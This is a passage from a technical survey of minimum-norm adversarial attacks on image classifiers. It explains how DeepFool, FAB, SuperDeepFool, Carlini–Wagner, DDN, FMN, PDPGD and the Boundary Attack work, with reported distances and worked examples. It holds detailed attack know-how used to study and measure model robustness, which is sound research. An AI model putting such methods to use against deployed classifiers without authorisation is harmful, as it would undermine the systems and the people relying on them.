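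DeepFool has no targeted version in its original form. Software versions add settings. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists limits on the number of iterations and the number of classes to test. Limiting the classes saves a lot of computation on ImageNet, where a full step needs the gradients of 1,000 scores, but the attack may then miss the nearest class.

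### The average relative change

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't report a median distance. They divide the length of each change by the length of the image and average over the N test images:

> ρ = (1/N) · Σ ‖r(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

A value of 0.2 means that the L2 norm of the change is, on average, a fifth of the image's L2 norm. For a digit with an L2 norm of 9, that is a distance of 1.8.

Unlike a median of absolute distances, this measure is a mean, and it divides each distance by the norm of the image. A change of length 1.2 therefore counts as 0.2 on an image with norm 6 but as 0.1 on an image with norm 12. Dividing by the norm helps when comparing datasets with different image sizes, because both lengths tend to grow with the number of pixels. But it also makes the result depend on what counts as zero brightness, because subtracting a constant from every pixel, as many networks do before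 processing an image, alters ‖x‖ but not the change made by the attack.

The other difference is that DeepFool searches for a change from the network's own prediction, so a clean image that the network already mislabels gets a positive distance, whereas a measure based on the true label gives it 0. Converting ρ into a median distance requires the individual distances and image norms.

The paper compared DeepFool with FGSM and with the slower optimization method that Szegedy and colleagues had used to find the first adversarial examples. The average relative L2 changes were:

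| Network | DeepFool | Szegedy and colleagues | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | – | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 |

On ImageNet, DeepFool changed GoogLeNet's prediction with perturbations whose L2 norm averaged only about 1/500 of the image's. It took 110 milliseconds per image on the MNIST LeNet, while the older optimization method took more than four seconds.

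The table's comparison with FGSM favors DeepFool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the same ε for every image, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so an image that a much smaller step would have fooled still counted at the full size. The comparison with the optimization method is more informative, and DeepFool's advantage there ranges from about 4% to 23%.

They also trained the four smaller networks for five more passes through the data, using only adversarial examples. With DeepFool's examples, measured robustness rose by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on Network in Network. With FGSM's examples, robustness sometimes fell, and the error on clean images rose, from 11.5% to 21.2% on Network in Network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that FGSM's changes were too large and could turn one digit into another. Doubling and tripling DeepFool's changes reduced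 the benefit, which supports this explanation. However, they measured robustness with DeepFool, so part of the gain could be specific to that attack.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained Network in Network on FGSM examples and measured its robustness during training with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM measurements overstated the improvement and did not show a loss of robustness after the first pass. They concluded that an imprecise attack can misrepresent how training affects a network. DeepFool later proved to have the same problem.

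### Why the distances are too long

DeepFool takes little compute because it stops at the first point it finds with a different label, usually after two or three steps. It therefore never searches for another such point closer to the original input.

Part of the excess comes from stepping past the boundary. If A's gap in the example closes faster than the gradient predicts, the boundary might lie only 0.4 away along the first step, but DeepFool still takes the full 0.5 and reports at least that. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) tested this in *SuperDeepFool* (first titled *Revisiting DeepFool*) by gradually shrinking DeepFool's changes to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The success rate dropped sharply only at about 90% of the original length. If the changes had ended on the boundary, even a slight shrinkage would have made most of them fail.

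The other part comes from the direction. At the nearest boundary point, the line back to the original image must be perpendicular to the boundary, but DeepFool doesn't ensure this. Each step is perpendicular to a linear approximation at the current point, and the sum of several steps can point in almost any direction. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between DeepFool's total change and the gradient at the end point, which would be 1 if the change were perpendicular to the boundary. It averaged 0.89 on a small CIFAR-10 network, but only 0.14 and 0.21 on two larger ones. A cosine of 0.14 is an angle of about 82 degrees, so those changes ran nearly along the boundary. They also proved that DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary under certain conditions, but the proof doesn't cover the direction of the total change.

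A two-pixel example shows the effect. Let u and v be the changes to the two pixels, ignore the overshoot and the valid pixel range, and let the original class lead by

> 1 − u − uv

At the original image, only u affects the lead. DeepFool therefore sets u to 1, reaches the boundary in one step and reports a distance of 1. But at that point v affects the lead as much as u, so the change is 45 degrees away from perpendicular to the boundary. The nearest boundary point, at u = 0.72 and v = 0.38, is at a distance of 0.82.

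A search along the line between the original image and the adversarial one can fix the stepping error but not the direction. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues added such a search to DeepFool and to their own attack on four CIFAR-10 networks, and got these L2 distances:

| Network | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | SuperDeepFool with line search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
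| Adversarially trained, 1 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Adversarially trained, 2 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Adversarially trained, 3 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

The line search cuts DeepFool's distances by 15% to 19%. On the standard network and the second adversarially trained one, most of the difference between the two attacks remains, so DeepFool's direction is the bigger problem there. On the third, the line search removes most of the difference. It takes very little compute and is probably worth adding for anyone who uses DeepFool to measure distance.

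### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) keeps DeepFool's linear approximation but changes where each step ends. The attack, usually called FAB, is one of the four in AutoAttack.

At each iteration, FAB finds two points on the approximate boundary. One is the point P(xᵢ) nearest to the current image, which is where DeepFool would go. The other is the point P(x₀) nearest to the original image. The next image is a weighted average of the two:

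> xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α) · P(xᵢ) + α · P(x₀)

The weight α is the current image's distance to the approximate boundary divided by the sum of the current and original images' distances to it. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, α is capped at 0.1. The linear approximation is reliable only near the current image, so the cap keeps the step close to that image. Even a small α pulls the search back towards the original image at every iteration.

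After finding an adversarial example, FAB records it, moves a tenth of the way back to the original image and continues. In the two-pixel example, the first crossing is at distance 1, as before. FAB moves back to distance 0.9, and its next step crosses the boundary at 0.92. After 100 iterations, the attack searches along the line from the best example to the original image. It can also restart from a random point at half the best distance so far.

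DeepFool ignores the valid pixel range when it computes its step and then clips any pixel that falls outside it, which can leave the image short of the approximate boundary. FAB instead finds the nearest point on that boundary that is also a valid image, which takes little more computation than sorting the pixel values.

With 100 restarts, Croce and Hein obtained these mean L2 distances:

| Network | DeepFool | FAB |
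|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, trained against L2 changes | 3.10 | 2.24 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ changes | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 changes | 0.91 | 0.70 |

DeepFool's distances are 13% to 38% longer, and the difference was far larger on an MNIST network trained against L∞ changes. These means exclude failed attacks, so they don't penalise DeepFool for images on which it found no adversarial example. Robust accuracy, averaged over the five networks in the table and five L2 budgets for each, was 49.2% under DeepFool and 39.6% under FAB. Croce and Hein also tested FAB's additions in several combinations and found that each one helped. Averaging in the second point improved on DeepFool even without the backward move.

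On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD with ten restarts was slightly stronger than FAB under L2 changes, leaving an average robust accuracy of 31.8% compared with 33.2% for FAB. FAB also needs much more computation than DeepFool, because 100 iterations with 100 restarts require 10,000 backward passes.

Scaling all the logits up by a constant factor does not change the steps of FAB or DeepFool, because the logit gap and its gradient grow together. PGD with its usual loss lacks this property. When logits are very large, the softmax gives the top class a probability so close to one that the computed gradient of the loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, PGD left a robust accuracy of 90.2%. After they divided the logits by a million, PGD with a suitable step size reduced it to 2.5%, while FAB reached 0.3% without rescaling.

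Their conclusion from this evidence that FAB is resistant to gradient masking is too broad, because FAB would still fail on a network whose logit gradients are themselves useless. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own gradient-based attack.

The standard version of FAB computes a gradient for every class, which is slow when there are many. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a version that needs less computation. It targets one high-scoring class at a time, though any wrong label still counts as a success. In the earlier example, it would try B before A. But in a later comparison, this version, run on ten classes, almost always beat the standard one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Trying several classes in turn may be better than relying on one linear estimate of which is nearest.

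How to choose those classes is still an open question. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, call choosing them by confidence naive and instead choose them by assuming that the classifier is nearly linear locally. They report that on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet their attack is five times faster than AutoAttack and succeeds on every sample that AutoAttack does, and on some additional ones.

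### SuperDeepFool

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues correct the direction more directly. SuperDeepFool first runs DeepFool until the label changes, at a point x̃. It then takes the gradient difference w at x̃, which is approximately perpendicular to the boundary there, and keeps only the part of the total change that lies along w:

> x ← x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀) · w / ‖w‖₂²) · w

If the new image still has its original label, DeepFool repeats the two operations from there until a projected image is adversarial. The last step is a line search.

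In the two-pixel example, DeepFool's change of (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71 and falls short of the boundary. One DeepFool step from there crosses the boundary at (0.65, 0.55), a distance of 0.85. A second round reduces the distance to 0.82, which matches the true minimum to two decimal places.

*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) had earlier proposed a similar attack, which reaches the boundary quickly and then moves along it to get closer to the original input. In SuperDeepFool, the order of the operations affects the distance. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the median L2 distance was 0.15 for DeepFool alone, 0.13 when single DeepFool steps alternated with single projections, and 0.10 when DeepFool ran all the way to the boundary before each projection.

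On larger networks, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues reported these median L2 distances, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets:

| Network | DeepFool | FAB | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.26 (14) | 0.11 (100) | 0.09 (25) |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.31 (23) | 0.10 (900) | 0.09 (37) |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 1.36 (34) | 0.81 (900) | 0.80 (49) |

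SuperDeepFool's distances are only slightly shorter than FAB's, so its main advantage over FAB is speed. Its distances are 41% to 71% shorter than DeepFool's, and it computes less than twice as many gradients.

The exact size of the gain is uncertain. DeepFool's distance on a standard CIFAR-10 network of the same design is 0.26 in this comparison and 0.19 in the line-search experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Cinà and colleagues warn that papers show each new attack beating its predecessors in comparisons with differing settings and computing budgets. Still, the improvement over DeepFool on that network is at least twofold with either figure, and Croce and Hein found a clear improvement with a different repair.

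SuperDeepFool can still miss the minimum, because a perpendicular change isn't always the shortest. Suppose the original class leads by 1 − u − v² in the two-pixel example. DeepFool goes to u = 1, where the change is already perpendicular to the boundary, so the projection doesn't alter it. The point u = 0.5, v = 0.71 is also on the boundary and is only 0.87 away. FAB's random restarts can find such closer points, but SuperDeepFool has no random restarts. On one robust MNIST network, another minimum-norm attack found a median distance of 1.26, compared with SuperDeepFool's 1.37, though that attack used about 20 times as many gradients.

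The choice of attack can also change conclusions about network design. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Adding the layer raised the median distance from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 with SuperDeepFool. Max-pooling may well make the network somewhat harder to fool, but most of the gain measured with DeepFool came from an increase in that attack's error.

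## The Carlini–Wagner attack: trading distance against misclassification

The Carlini–Wagner attack includes distance in the quantity it minimises, so it continues for thousands of steps rather than stopping as soon as the label changes, as DeepFool does. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) still called it the most effective white-box attack for L2, though they showed how to get similar distances with far less computation.

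### One sum instead of a constraint

The attack looks for the nearest image that the model assigns to a target class t. The condition C(x + δ) = t is hard for an optimiser to use, because the label stays constant over large regions and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a function f that is at most 0 exactly when the model predicts t. Writing Z for the logits, the version they settled on is

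> f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), 0 )

This is the amount by which the target's logit trails the highest other logit, or zero once the target leads. The attack minimises

> ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where the constant c sets how much the gap counts relative to the distance. An untargeted version uses the correct class's lead over its strongest rival as the gap.

The linear example of the handwritten 3 shows the effect of c. The gap to "8" is 0.9 and shrinks by 2.8 per unit of L2 distance in the best direction, so at distance s the sum is s² + c(0.9 − 2.8s) until the image reaches the boundary at s = 0.32. Setting the derivative to zero gives s = 1.4c. With c = 0.1, the minimum is at s = 0.14, where the model still classifies the image as "3", so the attack fails. From c = 0.23 upwards, the minimum lies on the boundary. A larger c doesn't move it, because f is zero beyond the boundary,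 leaving only the distance term.

The distance term also corrects the direction of the change. It pulls the image straight back towards the original, while f pushes it straight towards the boundary, so the two can cancel only where the total change is perpendicular to the boundary. In the two-pixel example with a lead of 1 − u − uv, DeepFool stopped at a distance of 1. For any c above about 1.05, the sum is smallest at the nearest boundary point, which is 0.82 away.

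### Searching for c

In these examples any sufficiently large c gives the right minimum, but gradient descent may not find it. If c is very large, the first steps reduce f and nearly ignore the distance, so the search can reach the boundary at a point farther from the original input than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but the distances grew.

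They therefore use a binary search for the smallest c that works. Suppose that 0.1 fails and 1 works in the linear example. The search tries 0.55, which works, then 0.325, which also works, then 0.21, which fails, and converges on 0.23. Each value needs a full run of the optimiser. When testing their design, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 iterations each, or up to 200,000 gradient computations per image, though the optimiser usually came close to its final result within 1,000 iterations. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took longer.

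Choosing the smallest working c is a rule of thumb. It gave a distance within 5% of the best c's result in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. Keeping the closest example from all the values tried closes some of this gap. These percentages only compare the same attack at different values of c, so they don't show how far the result is from the true minimum.

### Valid pixels, restarts and rounding

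To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the attack varies a new list of numbers w instead of the pixels themselves:

> x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any w gives a valid image. Carlini and Wagner also considered two simpler methods. One clips the image after each step, which can disrupt optimisers that use information from earlier steps. The other clips inside the objective, but then a pixel that has gone far beyond white has a gradient of zero and can get stuck.

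The tanh formula also has the drawback that pixels near 0 or 1, which include most MNIST pixels, change slowly. A small change in w changes a pixel of brightness p by 2p(1 − p) times as much, so a pixel at 0.01 changes only a twenty-fifth as much as one at 0.5. In the paper's tests, clipping after each step gave results about as good as tanh, while clipping inside the objective gave longer distances. The change of variables is therefore probably not the main reason the attack is strong.

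Gradient descent can also stop at a point that is not the nearest one, so Carlini and Wagner run it from several random points in a ball centered on the original image, whose radius is the shortest distance found so far. In the other two-pixel example, with a lead of 1 − u − v², a search that starts at the original image never changes v and misses the closer boundary point, as DeepFool did. A search that starts with v slightly above or below zero finds it.

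The last step is to round the pixel values, because a stored image has only 256 brightness levels. If rounding undoes a very small change, Carlini and Wagner adjust one pixel value at a time until the image is adversarial again. This never failed in their experiments. They report success rates for the rounded images.

### The confidence parameter

The full definition of f replaces the zero with −κ:

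> f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

With κ = 0, f stops falling when the image reaches the boundary, while with κ = 2 it keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds the next highest by 2. In the linear example, this increases the distance from 0.32 to (0.9 + 2)/2.8, or 1.04.

The longer distance is still a valid upper bound, but it is looser than necessary. It also depends on the scale of the logits, which can change without moving the boundary. κ should therefore be 0 when the aim is to measure distance, as *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) also points out.

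A positive κ helps make examples that also fool a second model. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on different halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of examples that also fooled the other rose with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. With a network that used defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped earlier attacks, reaching a similar share took κ = 40.

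### Seven versions of the objective

Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f on 1,000 MNIST cases. With a random target class and the tanh formula, the results were:

| Objective | Average size of change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss for the target | 4.35 | 100% |
| Gap between probabilities, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% |
| Smoothed gap between probabilities | 3.47 | 44% |
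| One half minus the target's probability, cut off at zero | 4.03 | 55% |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| Gap between logits, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% |
| Smoothed gap between logits | 3.53 | 100% |

Carlini and Wagner describe a factor of three between the best and worst objectives, and name cross-entropy, which most earlier work had used, as the worst. The table doesn't really support the second claim. Cross-entropy always succeeded, and its changes were only about a quarter larger than those from the logit gap. Three of the objectives based on probabilities failed on about half the images, and their averages look good only because they leave out these failures. For the hardest target class, the average change was 2.93 with the gap between probabilities and 6.03 with the gap between logits, but the probability gap succeeded in only 18% of cases. Ratios of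 three or more occur only for these three objectives, and only with one of the two clipping methods.

The averages may also be squared distances, although the paper calls them L2 distortion. Elsewhere it gives the attack's mean distance for a random target on MNIST as 1.76, whose square is 3.1. If the averages are squared, cross-entropy's distances are only about 12% longer.

The three objectives fail because probabilities saturate. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the line from an image to its adversarial example. Its probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary. With two classes and a logit gap of 14, the target's probability is about 0.0000008, and it rises by about 0.0000008 per unit as the gap starts to close. At the boundary it rises by 0.25 per unit, about 300,000 times faster.

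At the start of the search, c has to be large enough to make up for the tiny slope, or the image barely moves. Near the boundary the same c is 300,000 times too large, and the distance term has almost no effect just when it should be shrinking the perturbation, so no single c works for the whole run. For the objective that subtracts the target's probability from one half, the average c was about a million. The logit gap closes at a much steadier rate, so one value of c can work from start to finish.

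Carlini and Wagner apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, reporting an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. It is hard to see why the gradient should vanish in a targeted attack, because the loss is minus the logarithm of the target's probability, and the logarithm undoes the flattening. While the target's logit is far below the largest logit, the loss falls by almost one for each unit by which the gap closes, which would fit with the 100% success rate. An untargeted attack that tries to raise the loss for the correct class does have the problem, as PGD did on the CIFAR-10 defence with very large logits.

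### Easiest, random and hardest targets

Carlini and Wagner call the easiest, random and hardest target classes the best, average and worst cases. The mean L2 distances were:

| Dataset | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

For ImageNet, they approximated the easiest and hardest classes by trying 100 random targets out of 1,000.

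"Worst case" here means the largest distance over the target classes, which is the worst result for the attacker. When the worst case is taken over attacks, the term refers to the model's worst result, the smallest distance that any of the attacks finds. Only the distance for the easiest target class is comparable with the distance from an untargeted attack. Quoting the hardest-class distance as the ImageNet network's robustness would overstate it about sevenfold.

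### Comparison with earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner compared their attack's L2 distances for the easiest class with DeepFool's, which were 2.11 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet. DeepFool's distances were 1.6 to 5 times as long as theirs. For L2, their attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

Rony and colleagues did not consistently find an advantage this large. They trained a CIFAR-10 network of the same design and found a mean distance of 0.18 with DeepFool and 0.15 with Carlini–Wagner. On ImageNet, DeepFool found a smaller median distance than Carlini–Wagner, 0.27 compared with 0.40. Different implementations may explain part of the disagreement. On MNIST, though, DeepFool failed on a quarter of the images and its median distance was 2.29, compared with 1.41 for Carlini–Wagner. An attack that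 takes more computation is therefore often better than DeepFool but not always, even on standard networks.

### The L0 and L∞ versions

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly. It starts by allowing every pixel to change. After each successful run, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f at the adversarial example, which estimates how much that pixel contributes. It then fixes the least useful pixel at its original value and runs the L2 attack again from the previous solution. This continues until the L2 attack fails. Choosing the pixel with the smallest change instead led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

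For the easiest target class, the L0 version of the attack changed an average of 8.5 pixels on MNIST and 5.9 on CIFAR-10. JSMA, an earlier attack that adds pixels to the changed set instead of removing them, needed at least 17 and 20. The L0 version can still miss a smaller set because it never lets a pixel change again after fixing it at its original value.

Minimising the largest change directly works badly for L∞. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The distance term reduces only the first change, while f may increase the second, making it the larger one on the next step. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise the total amount by which changes exceed a threshold τ. They start with τ = 1. After each run, they lower τ by 10% if every change is below it, and otherwise end the search.

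The gain over earlier attacks is smaller in this norm. On MNIST the easiest-class distance was 0.13, compared with 0.14 for the basic iterative method. On CIFAR-10 the iterative method found a smaller distance than the new attack, 0.0078 compared with 0.0092, although the paper's abstract says the new attacks are never worse. The advantage is clearer for hard targets on ImageNet, where the new attack's distance was 0.01 and the iterative method's was 0.03.

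### Decoupled Direction and Norm

The search for c is the expensive part of the attack. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best value varied between images from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and was often higher on adversarially trained networks. Their own attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), does without c. It keeps a current size ε for the change and adjusts it according to whether the image is adversarial:

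1. Take a step in the direction that raises the cross-entropy loss, scaling the gradient to a fixed length.
2. If the image before this step was adversarial, reduce ε by 5%. Otherwise, increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the total change so that its L2 length is exactly ε, then clip the pixels to the valid range.

The step length falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run, and the attack returns the closest adversarial image it has seen. Scaling the gradient deals with the saturation of cross-entropy, because only the gradient's direction matters. Once the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, further steps no longer change its direction, and ε moves back and forth across the boundary. Each increase followed by a decrease also shrinks ε slightly, multiplying it by 0.9975.

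Rony and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. Carlini–Wagner tried nine values of c with up to 10,000 iterations each, but could stop early:

| Dataset and attack | Gradients per image | Median L2 distance | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 54,007 | 1.41 | 14 minutes |
| MNIST, DDN | 100 | 1.45 | 1.5 seconds |
| MNIST, DDN | 1,000 | 1.43 | 15 seconds |
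| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 36,009 | 0.145 | 30 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, DDN | 100 | 0.133 | 5 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, DDN | 1,000 | 0.132 | 48 seconds |
| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 21,309 | 0.398 | 35 hours |
| ImageNet, DDN | 100 | 0.323 | 10 minutes |
| ImageNet, DDN | 1,000 | 0.319 | 99 minutes |

DDN's distances were slightly longer than Carlini–Wagner's on MNIST and shorter on the other two datasets, and its shortest runs used hundreds of times fewer gradients. The results were closer on targeted attacks, where Carlini–Wagner's mean distance on CIFAR-10 was slightly shorter, at 0.280 compared with 0.287 for DDN's longest run.

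In the same experiments, the Carlini–Wagner distance depended heavily on the attack's settings. With only 100 iterations at a single c, the median distance on ImageNet rose from 0.40 to 0.96. With four values of c and 25 iterations each, it was 1.34. Rony and colleagues had tuned both short versions, so a less careful user could get even longer distances. A published distance is therefore hard to interpret without the number of search steps and iterations.

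DDN is also fast enough for adversarial training. Rony and colleagues ran 100 iterations of it at each training step, and their MNIST network kept 87.2% accuracy under L2 changes of up to 1.5. The network from Mądry and colleagues kept 67.3%, but it was at a disadvantage because it was trained on L∞ changes.

### Fast Minimum-Norm

DDN works only for L2. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues extends the idea to L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L∞. It uses the gap between logits instead of cross-entropy and allows changes shorter than ε. DDN always rescales the change to length ε, which works badly in norms other than L2.

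Until FMN finds an adversarial example, it sets ε with the linear formula behind DeepFool, adding the estimated distance to the boundary to the current size of the change:

> ε = ‖δ‖ + gap / ‖gradient of the gap‖

After the first success, FMN lowers ε by a small percentage whenever the image is adversarial and raises it when it isn't. It caps each reduced ε at the smallest adversarial distance found so far. The percentage shrinks during the run, so the search settles closer to the boundary. *HO-FMN* (2024), a follow-up about tuning the attack's settings, describes a version that starts with no limit on the perturbation size.

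With a budget of about 1,000 queries per run, Pintor and colleagues found these median L2 distances for untargeted attacks:

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| MNIST, trained against L∞ changes | 4.22 | 1.71 | 1.23 |
| MNIST, trained against L2 changes | 2.78 | 2.56 | 2.50 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ changes | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
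| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 changes | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Carlini–Wagner ran for only 250 iterations at each of its nine values of c, far fewer than its inventors used, so the table compares the attacks at a low iteration count. The table also takes the best of 10 to 16 runs for each image, with different settings or starting points, so the total computation was correspondingly higher. When every image used the same settings, FMN's median on the standard MNIST network rose to 1.61, worse than DDN's 1.47. FMN still did much better on the network trained against L∞ changes, with a median of 1.42 compared with DDN's 2.01.

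FMN also usually converges quickly. On the standard MNIST network, it took an average of 16 queries to come within 10% of the distance it reached after 1,000 queries. DDN took 12 and Carlini–Wagner took 110.

### Adjusting the penalty during the run

*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021), short for primal-dual proximal gradient descent, keeps the weighted sum but adjusts the image and the weight together in one run instead of restarting for every new weight. After each step, it increases the weight on misclassification if the model still classifies the image correctly and reduces it if the image is adversarial.

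The "proximal" part handles norms that gradient descent does not minimise well. After each gradient step on the loss, a separate formula shrinks the perturbation, as measured by the chosen norm. For L0 it sets small changes to zero, and for L∞ it reduces the largest changes to a common level. The L∞ step avoids the swapping between pixels that Carlini and Wagner introduced τ to prevent.

Matyasko and Chau gave their attack 500 iterations per start, with 10 or 100 random starts and another 500 iterations to refine the best result. Carlini–Wagner had its full nine values of c with 10,000 iterations each. The mean L2 distances, leaving out images that the model already misclassified, were:

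| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | PDPGD, 10 starts | PDPGD, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| MNIST, trained against L∞ changes | 2.08 | 1.71 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| MNIST, trained against L2 changes | 2.34 | 2.29 | 2.20 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.213 | 0.211 | 0.204 | 0.202 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ changes | 0.728 | 0.751 | 0.699 | 0.695 |
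| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 changes | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.685 | 0.682 |

Matyasko and Chau's attack with 10 starts took about two minutes on 1,000 MNIST images, compared with about an hour for Carlini–Wagner. The speedup was much smaller on CIFAR-10 with 100 starts, where their attack took 2.8 hours and Carlini–Wagner took 4.2.

On five of the six networks, Carlini–Wagner's distances are only 3% to 7% longer than the shortest in the table. On the MNIST network trained against L∞ changes, they are almost twice as long, even though the attack had up to 90,000 iterations per image. Pintor and colleagues suggest that such robust networks have noisy gradients and flat regions around the clean images, which would hinder the first steps of a gradient-based attack.

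## The Boundary Attack: walking along the boundary with labels alone

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, usually random noise, and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack instead start at or near the original and follow gradients outwards. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label, so noisy or vanishing gradients don't affect it, but it needs a very large number of queries (runs of the model on one image).

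### How the walk works

For an untargeted attack, the starting image has a random value in every pixel, and the attack redraws it if the model happens to give the correct label. For a targeted attack, the start is any image that the model assigns to the target class. Let d be the current image's L2 distance from the original. The attack repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random change to every pixel from a bell curve and scale the whole change to length δ · d.
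2. Add it to the current image, then move the result onto the sphere of radius d around the original. This is a sideways step, because the distance from the original stays the same.
3. If the label is still wrong, move towards the original by a fraction ε of the distance.
4. If the label is still wrong after that, keep the new image. If either check fails, go back to the previous one.

The attack also keeps every pixel within the valid range. Because it accepts only misclassified images, a user can stop it at any time and have a valid upper bound on the minimal distance. The attack can use any yes-or-no test in place of misclassification, such as whether the correct class has dropped out of the model's top five.

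If an attack changes two pixels by u and v, and the label is wrong wherever u is at least 1, the nearest adversarial point is (1, 0). At (1, 1), the walk is 1.41 from the original. A sideways step in one direction leads to (1.10, 0.89), where the label is still wrong. Moving 5% towards the original then gives (1.05, 0.84), which the attack keeps because the label is still wrong and the distance has fallen to 1.34. A sideways step in the other direction leads to (0.90, 1.09), where the label is correct, so the attack goes back to (1, 1).

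With two pixels there are only two sideways directions, and one of them is right. A real image has thousands, so most of a random step goes in directions that don't help. On MNIST, the part of a random step that points in any one chosen direction is typically 1/28 of the step's length. On a 224×224 colour image it is about 1/390, so progress is much slower.

### Two step sizes that adapt

The attack adjusts δ and ε as it runs. It chooses δ based on the share of sideways steps that keep the label wrong. If the current image is right next to a flat boundary, about half of these steps should succeed, because whenever a step in one direction stays on the wrong side, the opposite step crosses the boundary. When the share is much lower, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, and the attack reduces δ. When the share is close to half or higher, it increases δ. The idea comes from trust-region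 methods in optimisation, which rely on a simple local approximation only within a radius that they keep adjusting.

The fraction ε depends on the angle between the boundary and the line to the original image. After the sideways step to (1.10, 0.89), the attack can move up to 9% of the way to the original before u drops below 1. The attack lowers ε if too many of these moves fail and raises it if too many succeed.

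At the nearest point, (1, 0), the circle around the original curves away from the boundary on both sides. A sideways step of 0.1 in either direction gives u = 0.995, where the label is correct again. The attack therefore shrinks both step sizes, and Brendel and colleagues consider it converged when ε approaches zero.

Convergence means only that the attack can no longer find an improvement nearby. When Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on the same image, the runs ended in two different minima at similar distances. The earlier two-pixel example, in which the original class leads by 1 − u − v², shows how this can happen. It has two nearest boundary points, at v = 0.71 and v = −0.71, and the first few random steps determine which one a run approaches. If one point were farther away than the other, a run could still end there, because its steps would soon be too short to reach the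 nearer one.

Randomness also helps in this example. The Boundary Attack would continue from u = 1, v = 0, where DeepFool stops, because sideways steps in both directions stay adversarial. Repeating the attack and keeping the shortest distance further reduces the risk of a poor minimum, though ten runs on one image give little evidence of how often this is needed.

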